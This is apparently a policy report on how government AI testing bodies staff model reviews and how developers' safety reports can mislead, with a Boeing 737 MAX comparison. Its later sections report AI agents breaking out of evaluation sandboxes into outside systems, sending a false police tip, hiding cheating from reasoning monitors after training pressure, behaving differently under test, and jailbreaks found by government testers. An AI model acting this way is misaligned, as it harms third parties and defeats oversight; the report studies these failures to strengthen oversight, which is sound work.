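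The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to lead it. The White House removed him in April, four days after he started, reportedly because officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that Arvind Raman, head of the parent institute, then became acting director. He was still doing both jobs in November. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

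Transformer also notes that people in Washington regard CAISI's technical staff as some of the best in the government. They include Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that people who can test models could easily earn more at private companies. Candidates for these jobs would also have to consider what happened to Burns.

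UK AISI has found hiring easier. It can pay more than the normal civil service scale, and it tells applicants that many of its technical roles are open to people of nearly all nationalities. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, says the government set it up to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about two years of spending at its current rate, so the effect on staffing depends on how many years the money has to last.

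The difference in size shows, at least in the findings that developers publish. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI discovered. This is weak evidence about CAISI's competence, because CAISI may give developers classified findings that they can't publish.

### How much work does one model take?

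Stein and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of the work involved. In the first half of 2024, they divided an audit of one advanced model, or of a major update such as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, into about twenty tasks. For each task, they estimated a range for the people and time needed then. They also forecast a range for 2025 to 2027, assuming "high criticality", which means that the possible harm is severe, the risks are hard to predict and a developer's claims are expensive to check.

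The table converts the main entries in that forecast into person-months, a person-month being the work of one full-time employee for one month.

| Task for one model | Stein and colleagues' estimate | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the evidence on company governance | 1 person for 1–2 weeks | 0.25–0.5 |
| Judge the evidence on training data | 1 person for 1–2 weeks | 0.25–0.5 |
| Judge the evidence on cybersecurity | 1–3 people for 1 month | 1–3 |
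| Judge the evidence from model tests | 3–20 people for 1 month | 3–20 |
| **All judging** | | **4.5–24** |
| **Run the four heaviest kinds of model test** | 10–100 people for 1 month on each | **40–400** |

Judging corresponds roughly to document review, and running the heavy tests to re-testing. In one of the four kinds of test, specialists in fields such as biological weapons question the model at length to find out what it knows. In another, evaluators give the model extra tools to draw out its abilities, for example to see whether it can copy itself to other computers or deceive its overseers. The third kind combines behavioural experiments with monitoring of how people use the model. In the fourth, evaluators use pilot studies and simulations to study the model's wider effects on society.

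Stein and colleagues called their work a first approximation. They meant each range as an 80% confidence interval, so they expected the true figure to fall outside it about one time in five. Adding the four ranges gives a total of 40 to 400 people. If the errors in the four estimates are unrelated, the real total will usually fall well inside that range, because the four figures are unlikely to all be 10 or all be 100. If the errors share a cause, such as a general misjudgement of how hard it is to bring out a model's abilities, the estimates will be too high or too low together, and the full range is realistic.

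The figures also leave out some necessary work. Project management for the four parts of the audit would add 3.25 to 8 person-months, raising the total for judging one model to between 8 and 32 person-months. The forecast covers only running tests, judging the results and organising the work, not designing the tests.

### From one model to a year of releases

The yearly workload depends on how many models need a review, which depends on what counts as a major update. OpenAI alone gave governments access to three models between May and September 2026: GPT-5.5 Cyber, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Tom's Hardware counts five major American developers that let CAISI test their models before release. If each produced four models a year that needed a review, there would be 20 reviews, not counting European or Chinese companies.

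CAISI's own record suggests a similar number. The Commerce Department said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. That is about 23 a year over the 21 months since its first agreements with developers, although the total may include repeated tests of the same model. Twenty models a year is an assumption, and 10 or 40 would also be plausible.

| Models a year | Full-time staff to judge the evidence | Full-time staff to run the four heavy tests |
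|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4–20 | 33–333 |
| 20 | 8–40 | 67–667 |
| 40 | 15–80 | 133–1,333 |

The EU's safety unit could therefore manage document review. If its 40 staff spent half their time on it, they could judge the evidence on 10 to 53 models a year. At the low end of that range, they couldn't keep up with 20 models a year, but they could still properly read the reports on the ten most worrying ones.

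The review bodies do not have enough staff to re-test everything. Forty people working on nothing else could run all four heavy tests on one to 12 models a year. UK AISI's 90 technical staff could cover three to 27 if they did nothing else, but some of them do research or build tests.

Even these averages understate the staff needed, because companies don't release models at regular intervals. The American framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its release. To run the four tests in that time, a review body needs 40 to 400 people at once for a single model, and twice as many if two companies release models in the same month. A team sized for the yearly average would have to drop other work or cut the tests short.

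The AI Office is under less time pressure, because it can spread the work over the months after a release.

Salaries alone would put full re-testing beyond CAISSI's means. At $10,000 a month per person, about the top of the AI Office's advertised salaries, staff for the four tests on 20 models would cost between $8 million and $80 million, before computing costs. The lower figure would take most of the centre's regular budget, and the upper figure is close to UK AISI's entire budget.

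A review body could go beyond reading a report without the staff needed to repeat every test. Stein and colleagues estimate that automated benchmarks take one to three person-weeks, and simple tests that need some manual prompting take two to five. Together they add 0.75 to 2 person-months per model, which is small compared with the staff time needed to judge the evidence. A unit that judged the evidence on 20 models and repeated the standard benchmarks on all of them would need between 9 and 43 people. This kind of spot check would catch a misreported score, but only people able to run a browser trial like OpenAI's could tell whether its experts had stopped too early.

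A review body could also save the heavy tests for a few models. Running all four tests on the year's three most worrying models would take 10 to 100 people. But the choice of those three would rest mainly on what developers have written about their own models, so a model whose developer had underestimated it would be less likely to be picked.

### What other regulators employ

Stein and colleagues used the task-by-task figures to check another of their estimates, based on how many staff American regulators use for comparable work. They estimated that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 40 staff auditing the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has about 1,200 evaluating medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration about 1,800 certifying and inspecting aircraft and airlines. The AI Office, UK AISI and CAISI together have fewer than 500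 people, less than half the FDA's number for devices alone, though the FDA has far more products to review.

The researchers adjusted for this by dividing each regulator's staff by its industry's revenue and multiplying by $25 billion, their figure for the American generative AI industry's revenue in 2024. By this method, nuclear-style oversight of AI would need 1,250 to 2,000 people, aviation-style oversight 600 to 900, and oversight like that of medical devices 100 to 200. They concluded that a jurisdiction the size of the US would need hundreds of auditors if the risks of advanced AI remained high and uncertain.

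The nuclear number is the least reliable. It starts from a guess that the US market for nuclear-plant cybersecurity is worth $0.36 billion. With 36 staff, that gives 100 people per billion dollars, but the paper's calculation uses 67. A deeper problem with the method, which Stein and colleagues acknowledge, is that an industry's revenue is a poor guide to how many audits it needs. For example, a developer can double its sales of one model without adding any models to test.

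The medical-device comparison, which yields 100 to 200 people, is closer to what European politicians have asked for. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the AI Office's compliance and safety units should have at least 200 staff between them. If all 200 worked on models, they could judge the evidence on 20 models a year and still run the four heavy tests on between five and 58 models. In practice many would be lawyers and administrators. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told the AFP news agency in October 2026 that staffing was nowhere near enough to match the risks, but he didn't say how many people were needed.

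Regulators also differ in their share of technical staff, which Stein and colleagues put at 70–90% in aviation and medical devices. At UK AISI it was about 36% in August 2025. The two counts may define "technical" differently, since Stein and colleagues inferred theirs partly from job advertisements, but even so, not all 250 employees can test a model.

### Could the estimate be wrong?

In a rough comparison, CAISI's record doesn't easily fit the forecast. At the lowest estimate of 40 person-months per assessment, the four heavy tests would take 1,600 person-months for 40 assessments. Eighty people working on nothing else for 21 months would provide 1,680, and CAISI probably had fewer than 80. It concentrates on hacking, biological and chemical risks, so it may not need the studies of user behaviour and social effects. Leaving those out halves the minimum to 800 person-months, which is still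 about half the time of 80 people over that period.

The centre must therefore have used much less labour on a typical assessment than Stein and colleagues expected. Good testers may need fewer people for re-testing than the forecast suggests, or the assessments may have been much lighter than full re-tests. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its reports, so outsiders can't compare its latest work with the forecast.

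Automation could reduce the number of staff needed. In the forecast, an automated benchmark takes at most three people for a week, while an expert trial takes at least ten for a month, so turning an expert trial into a reliable automated test would cut the labour by a factor of at least 13. Review bodies can also use tests built by others. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) reported that the company Scale had released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

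But the savings don't last if the tests become too easy for the models, as ExploitBench did for Astra. Each time that happens, somebody has to build a harder test, and the forecast leaves that work out.

Testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, also takes more work than testing a chatbot. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester can find only by checking every step. There is still no standard process for this.

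Anthropic searched more than 140,000 evaluation runs for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Spending five minutes on each run would take one person about 11,700 hours, or roughly 73 person-months, which is three times the upper estimate for judging all the evidence on one model. A government team of 40 could not read logs on that scale by hand. It would have to use software, probably another AI model, to pick out the suspicious runs, and its staff would then need to know whether the software had missed any.

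## What can a reviewer miss in a developer's report?

In July 2026, Anthropic used software to search about 141,000 evaluation runs and reported three break-ins. All three had happened, but the list was incomplete. In August, while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, the company found runs that the search had missed. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

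Reviewers will probably meet true but misleading statements more often than lies. Lying is risky because the European Commission can fine a developer for a false answer, and any employee who knows the answer is false may report it. A true statement that misleads carries less risk, and the developer may not notice that it misleads. The table gives six invented examples.

| True sentence in a report | What may be wrong | What to ask for | Lightest review likely to catch it |
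|---|---|---|---|
| "The model did not break into the browser." | Testers gave it too little time or poor tools | Results at several levels of effort, and why each run ended | Spot check, or re-testing with at least as much effort |
| "It failed all 20 attempts." | Twenty attempts cannot rule out a dangerous success rate | Attempts per task, and how the score combines them | Document review |
| "It scores about the same as its predecessor." | Both models are near the top of what the test can measure | The highest achievable score, and results on a harder test | Document review |
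| "It is below our threshold." | The company moved or reinterpreted the threshold after seeing the result | Dated versions of the threshold and the scoring rule | Document review, with the older versions to hand |
| "We tested Model X." | The tested version was weaker than the released one | An identifier for each version | Spot check |
| "We ran the following tests." | The company ran others and left them out | A log of every evaluation that staff started | Spot check |

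### How hard did the testers try?

A reviewer can conclude little from a model's failed attack without knowing what resources the model had. The most useful thing the reviewer can request is results at several levels of effort. If the score was still rising at the highest level, the testers stopped before they found the model's limit.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos models. For UK AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, it counts only runs with a budget of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), except for an older model, GPT-4o, which had a limit of 10 million. GPT-4o's performance had levelled off long before that limit, so a larger budget would not have helped.

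Refusals can also lower a model's score. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company ran those evaluations without the filters it uses on its public models, but kept the models' safety training. A safety-trained model may refuse part of a hacking test, and a careless tester could record the refusal as inability. A reviewer should ask how often the model refused, and whether the developer also tested a version that does not refuse.

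Few companies have put in writing how hard they will try to elicit a model's capabilities. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks on whether they justify their elicitation methods. OpenAI's scored 90%, Anthropic's and Microsoft's scored 75%, and five scored zero. A high score shows that a company knows what thorough elicitation involves. Its staff could still end a particular run too soon, which a reviewer would learn only from the logs or by asking them.

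If government testers re-test a model and get better performance from it than the developer did, the developer's elicitation was weak. A worse result is less informative, because the most likely explanation is that the testers had less time and computing power. Few review bodies could match the 64 sub-agents and many hours that OpenAI gave Astra. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, in which case neither the developer's results nor the government's show how the models will behave for users.

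### How much do 20 failures prove?

Suppose a developer has a model attack a hardened system 20 times, and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has a true chance *p* of success, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. By the usual 95% standard, the result rules out only values of *p* that make this chance less than 5%, which are those above 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14.

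A model that fails all 20 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of about 14%, or one in seven. An attacker who could try ten times with such a model would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The 14% is an upper bound at 95% confidence, and a true rate near zero fits the result better, but 20 failures are far too few to show that the model cannot do the task.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible (95% bound) |
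|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A reviewer should not expect 299 expert trials. Astra needed 29 hours for its first successful browser attack, and 299 trials of that length, one after another, would take almost a year. But the reviewer can reasonably ask the developer to state the bound next to the result and say whether a 14% success rate would have changed its risk assessment. If it would have, the developer needs to run more trials.

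The formula also accounts only for chance. Twenty runs with the same inadequate tools may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one run.

Developers also score repeated attempts in different ways. UK AISI reports the average success rate of single attempts at its hacking challenges. OpenAI counts a model as passing one of its simulated network attacks if any of 16 attempts succeeds, and Anthropic has used the best of eight on a test involving flawed financial contracts. A model that succeeds on 5% of single attempts would score about 34% with the best of eight and 56% with the best of 16. Counting the best of several attempts makes sense for dangerous abilities, because real attackers can retry. But a reader comparing one company's 56% with another's 5% could conclude that two equally capable models are far apart.

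Comparisons between models are also unreliable when each model makes only a few attempts. UK AISI found that the released version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But if Mythos and one of its rivals had the same true success rate, and three of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, all three successes would belong to Mythos about one time in ten. The case for Mythos being stronger also rests on its results in many other tests.

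A reviewer can catch all of this from the report if the developer gives the number of attempts. If the report gives only a percentage, the reviewer can ask for the counts, which the developer can easily supply.

### When a test stops telling models apart

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in hacking ability, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of tests. Epoch AI found that many of these tests were nearly saturated, with both models close to the maximum score. On newer and harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Mythos was well ahead.

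The highest achievable score on a test can be well below 100%. ExploitGym has 898 software flaws, and its creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack a model must carry out. If the highest achievable score is 65%, a model that scores 60% has done about 92% of what is possible, though its score looks middling in the developer's report. The reviewer has to know the test well enough to ask about its maximum, or find someone who does.

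A score of zero can hide differences between models. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks built by Irregular, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%. Either model might have been one step short of finishing or made little progress. Partial results, such as the number of steps completed, would show which.

Tests also saturate quickly. ExploitBench still separated the leading models in June, three months before Astra's perfect score. Repeating a saturated test gives the same uninformative score, so re-testing helps only if the reviewers use a harder test.

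### Thresholds that move

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework with specific capability thresholds. It released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 and the final framework in August, with the thresholds removed. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the ones in the draft. Under the final version, xAI could have written truthfully that the model had crossed no numerical threshold.

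A company can also lower its standards without editing its written framework. Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic that both allowed the company to judge its safeguards against what competitors were doing. Under Anthropic's framework, the company might reduce its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, after the grading.

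Stelling and colleagues gave 780 grades, one for each framework on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it for consistency. The team published its reasoning and the relevant quotation for every grade, so readers can check the grades.

Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI's was second at 33%. Google DeepMind's scored 20%, and Cohere's was last at 8%. A framework combining any company's best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so a company could do much better by copying its peers. No company scored above 10% on setting a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. A regulator cannot catch a company lowering its standard if the standard isn't measurable.

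Stelling and colleagues' marks are better for finding gaps than for ranking companies. They put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted safety research and published model reports. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present, so a company could earn a good mark for a threshold set far too high. Their organisation, SaferAI, disclosed that it had helped to write the third-placed framework, which belongs to the Emirati company G42.

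Reviewers can catch a changed threshold with little effort by keeping dated copies of every framework and scoring rule and comparing them. Companies could make this easier by publishing a list of changes with reasons. Stelling and colleagues found cases where commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Re-testing the model does not help, because it does not check whether the company changed the threshold.

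### Which version did they test?

Part of the argument about Mythos arose because two groups were discussing different models under the same name. Anthropic had an early internal version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one, which it gave to selected organisations in April. Some testers had used the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI put the April version about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The margins of error are wide and overlap, at three to 13 months for Mythos and one to five for GPT-5.5.

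Developers test models throughout training, so a report on the version released in May could easily include a result from a version tested in March. A reader cannot tell unless the developer gives a date and a model identifier for each result. In a spot check, the reviewer can compare the identifier in the test logs with that of the released model.

A government's own tests can also miss later changes to a model. The US government may test a model weeks before its release, and the developer can keep changing it in the meantime. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a model and the software around it change. It recommends that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change.

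### Results that never reach the report

A missing result is the hardest problem for a reviewer to notice by reading a report. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings. Hiring outside testers doesn't solve this if the developer controls what the testers publish. Stelling and colleagues checked whether twelve companies had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and all twelve scored zero.

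Sometimes the whole report is missing or late. xAI released Grok 4 without one, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published its safety report weeks after releasing the model in 2025, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome".

Google's reports have since grown much longer. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217 pages, with sections on elicitation, outside testing and how each result compares with Google's thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but found the report frustrating because he could not work out what many of its scores meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with one older model on some measures and another on others, so that Argon always came out ahead.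 Each comparison may be accurate, but a reviewer who wanted a full comparison would ask for every model's score on every measure, which Google presumably has.

A reader who knows the test can spot smaller gaps. Epoch AI records that OpenAI uses 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a public test of attacks on web applications. OpenAI may have had a good reason to drop the other six, and a reviewer could find out by asking.

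To find results that the report omits entirely, a reviewer needs the developer's internal records. Every large evaluation runs as scheduled computing jobs, so a list of the jobs run on a model should include the unreported ones. The European Commission could demand this list under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, while CAISI and UK AISI could only ask for it. Re-testing the model would reveal an omitted result only if the government happened to test the same ability.

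### How far can outsiders get with public evidence?

Epoch AI's review is a good test of what document review can achieve, because its staff had no special access to Mythos. They combined about 15 hacking tests into one index, corrected for flawed questions and saturated scores, and separated the early version of Mythos from the released one. They published within about two months of the model's announcement. They concluded that Anthropic was right about one of its two main claims, that Mythos was much better at turning a known flaw into a working attack.

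They could not settle Anthropic's other claim, that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in the first place. The number of serious flaws recorded in 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these months followed the start of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for organisations to search their software with Mythos. More searching would have turned up more flaws even with an older model.

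Other evidence suggested that older models were already good at this. The startup AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already checked its code with other AI tools, and Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

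Anthropic could probably have answered the question with a simple experiment, running Mythos and its predecessor on the same code with the same budget and counting the real flaws each found. Epoch AI could not make Anthropic run this experiment, or see the results if Anthropic had already run it. A review body with the right to demand documents could at least find out whether such results exist. UK AISI could run the comparison itself if Anthropic gave it both models.

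Epoch AI also relied on government work, since its index includes UK AISI's results. The April version's lead became clear partly because the institute had tested that version. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute reported significant improvement on multi-step attacks. A skilled reader can learn a lot from published results, but some of the best were public only because a government body re-tested the model and chose to publish.

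### Failures the developers had not noticed

None of the requests in the table will produce information that the developer lacks. The incidents of 2026 show that a company can go a long time without knowing what its models did during its own tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes events from 12 May, when an agent left an unauthorised note for other agents, to 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its wider significance, and the company resumed its hacking evaluations after repairs. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems the following week. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm. If OpenAI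 had filed a model report in June that described its test environments as sealed off, the people who wrote it might well have believed that description.

Anthropic learned about its cases even later, and only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The earliest of the first three was from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which had built the tests, knew that the machines were connected to the internet. Two of the three victims had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published. The January case went undiscovered for about seven months.

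In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It based this largely on the models' written reasoning, which treated the real internet as part of a simulation. In September, after re-running the models from points in the middle of the incidents with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. A reviewer who read the same logs in July would probably have made the same mistake, because the new conclusion came from the experiments rather than the logs.

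Anthropic also admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests aimed at it.

For its second search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that misses up to half of such incidents could still find all four. Even with a detection rate of 47%, it would do so about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. A reviewer could ask it to plant a few dozen realistic fake incidents among the records and count how many the search finds.

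The search for serious break-ins was also not designed to find every smaller failure. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic found out on 28 September. The police had already treated the tip as spam, but called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In the same review, Anthropic found that its models had exploited a flaw in a university's server, submitted a real government form and reached public data normally available only for a fee.

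A simple check of the test environment could have prevented some of the year's break-ins. In Anthropic's first three cases, someone could have tried to open an outside website from one of the test machines. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. Trying to open a website would have revealed nothing in OpenAI's case, because its models got out by exploiting unknown flaws. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a further review found other misconfigured test environments, though no model had used them to reach outside systems.

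### What government testers found

Government testers have found flaws that developers' own tests had missed, mostly in safeguards. They usually look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that the model answers something it should refuse. Anthropic credits UK AISI and CAISI with finding several universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in the filters protecting its models, and describes changes it made in response. CAISI also reported two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with other techniques, it had managed to take over a user's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of the report, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

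The findings in the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable fit a consistent pattern. UK AISI wrote that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, though finding them was getting harder. For certain kinds of harmful request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier.

Safeguards are well suited to re-testing because one successful attack by a government tester is enough to disprove a developer's claim that nobody can get past its filters, however many earlier attempts failed. A small team can therefore be useful without repeating the developer's whole programme. If government testers find no way past the filters, that is only weak evidence that the filters work, just as 20 failed attacks would be.

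A reviewer's finding does not oblige the developer to act. Callahan (2026) reported in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks that let GPT-5.6 develop attacks on its own. Callahan criticised OpenAI for releasing the model anyway. The criticism is fair if OpenAI left those jailbreaks working, but if it fixed them before release, the process worked as intended. UK AISI could check by trying the jailbreaks again on the public version.

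People outside government have made similar discoveries while working on developers' premises, with access that public testers lack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That is less than one person-month of work, which any of the three main review bodies could staff.

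### Admissions that a reviewer can use

Much of the evidence against developers' self-assessments comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic published the police tip, its own wrong interpretation and the failure of its audits. Outsiders probably would not have learned of most of these otherwise.

Google did something similar in October. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during one training run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any released model. During the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in its reasoning. The share of its cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2%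 to about 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned its cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

Suppose the model cheated 1,000 times at the start and 1,260 times at the end. Staff who relied on its written reasoning would have seen about 890 cases at first and 800 later. They could have truthfully told a reviewer that detected cheating had fallen by a tenth, even though actual cheating had risen by 26%.

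After Google's disclosure, review bodies have reason to ask every developer that relies on reading its models' reasoning whether any reward or penalty in training depended on what the model wrote in that reasoning. A company that has never checked may not know, and would have to go through its training records to find out.

Review bodies have some influence over whether developers keep making such admissions. A company that publishes an embarrassing finding invites press coverage and, since August 2026, possibly a letter from the Commission. If regulators question only the companies that disclose problems, a developer's lawyers will reasonably advise it to disclose less. After Anthropic's October report, the sensible next step would be to ask OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI whether they had searched their own records in the same way and what they had found.

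## What happened when other regulators relied on firms' own assessments?

Aircraft makers, banks and drug companies have assessed their own products for government reviewers for decades. Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the arrangements in different industries work, but other investigators have compared companies' assessments in aviation, banking and medicine with what happened afterwards.

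### Aviation: employees who certify their employer's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every airliner that an American company builds. For more than 50 years it has appointed people in the industry to do part of this work. Under a programme it set up in 2005, a large manufacturer can choose these people from its own staff. They check the company's designs against the FAA's rules, while the company pays and supervises them. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

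The FAA relied on Boeing's own assessments for much of the certification of the 737 MAX, which it approved in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

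Two investigations reconstructed the approval. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after collecting about 600,000 pages of records over 18 months. For the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities spent two weeks examining Boeing's certification documents. The House report is much harsher, but the two agree on the main facts.

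In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the plane was approved, Boeing had 79 of 91. The delegated tasks included two safety assessments covering MCAS, which the FAA had originally decided to approve itself. In December 2016 the FAA accepted a new version of the first assessment and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a new version of the second because some information needed correcting, but at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version.

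Boeing had meanwhile made MCAS much more powerful. The original version acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also acted at low speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing did not redo the safety assessment after changing the software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the assessment covered Revision C of the software's requirements. Engineers added the low-speed function in Revision D, and the aircraft entered service with Revision E. Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case and concluded that the old assessment was still good enough.

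About three hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. House investigators could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

#### What Boeing told the FAA

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They warned in their notes that emphasising it as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA at the company agreed to the plan.

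In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and rated the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in an internal document that it updated six times between 2015 and 2018. It never told the FAA, because no rule required it to.

Boeing says in its defence that it repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name, and that FAA staff watched the expanded version during test flights. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that Boeing did not hide the software's existence. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information had reached separate groups of FAA staff in fragments, so none of them understood what the system could do. None of the 88 papers the FAA wrote on technical questions about the 737 MAX was specifically about MCAS.

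A closer reading of the documents might not have been enough. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed its own approval of MCAS. Its draft report concluded that an independent reviewer could not have judged the safety assessment effectively from the document alone, because Boeing had explained the system poorly and scattered its description. It also found that Boeing had broken no rules. The international team still believed that the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had been more involved. The engineering supports that judgement, though it was made in hindsight. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in December 2015 one of Boeing's FAA representatives had asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble.

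#### Forty-five people overseeing 1,500

The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, and about 1,500 Boeing employees worked as FAA representatives. That is about 33 representatives for each member of the office, or more than 60 for each of its 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, who had to approve the work the FAA had kept and supervise the work it had delegated.

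In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the FAA had no proper method for working out how many people this supervision needed, and that its inspectors often reported minor problems such as paperwork errors while missing more serious ones. Overstretched reviewers can easily end up doing this, because a missing signature is quicker to find than a bad assumption.

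Representatives inside Boeing could have made up for some of the shortage, since they understood the aircraft. But Boeing instructed them in its procedures to try to resolve concerns internally before taking them to the FAA. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

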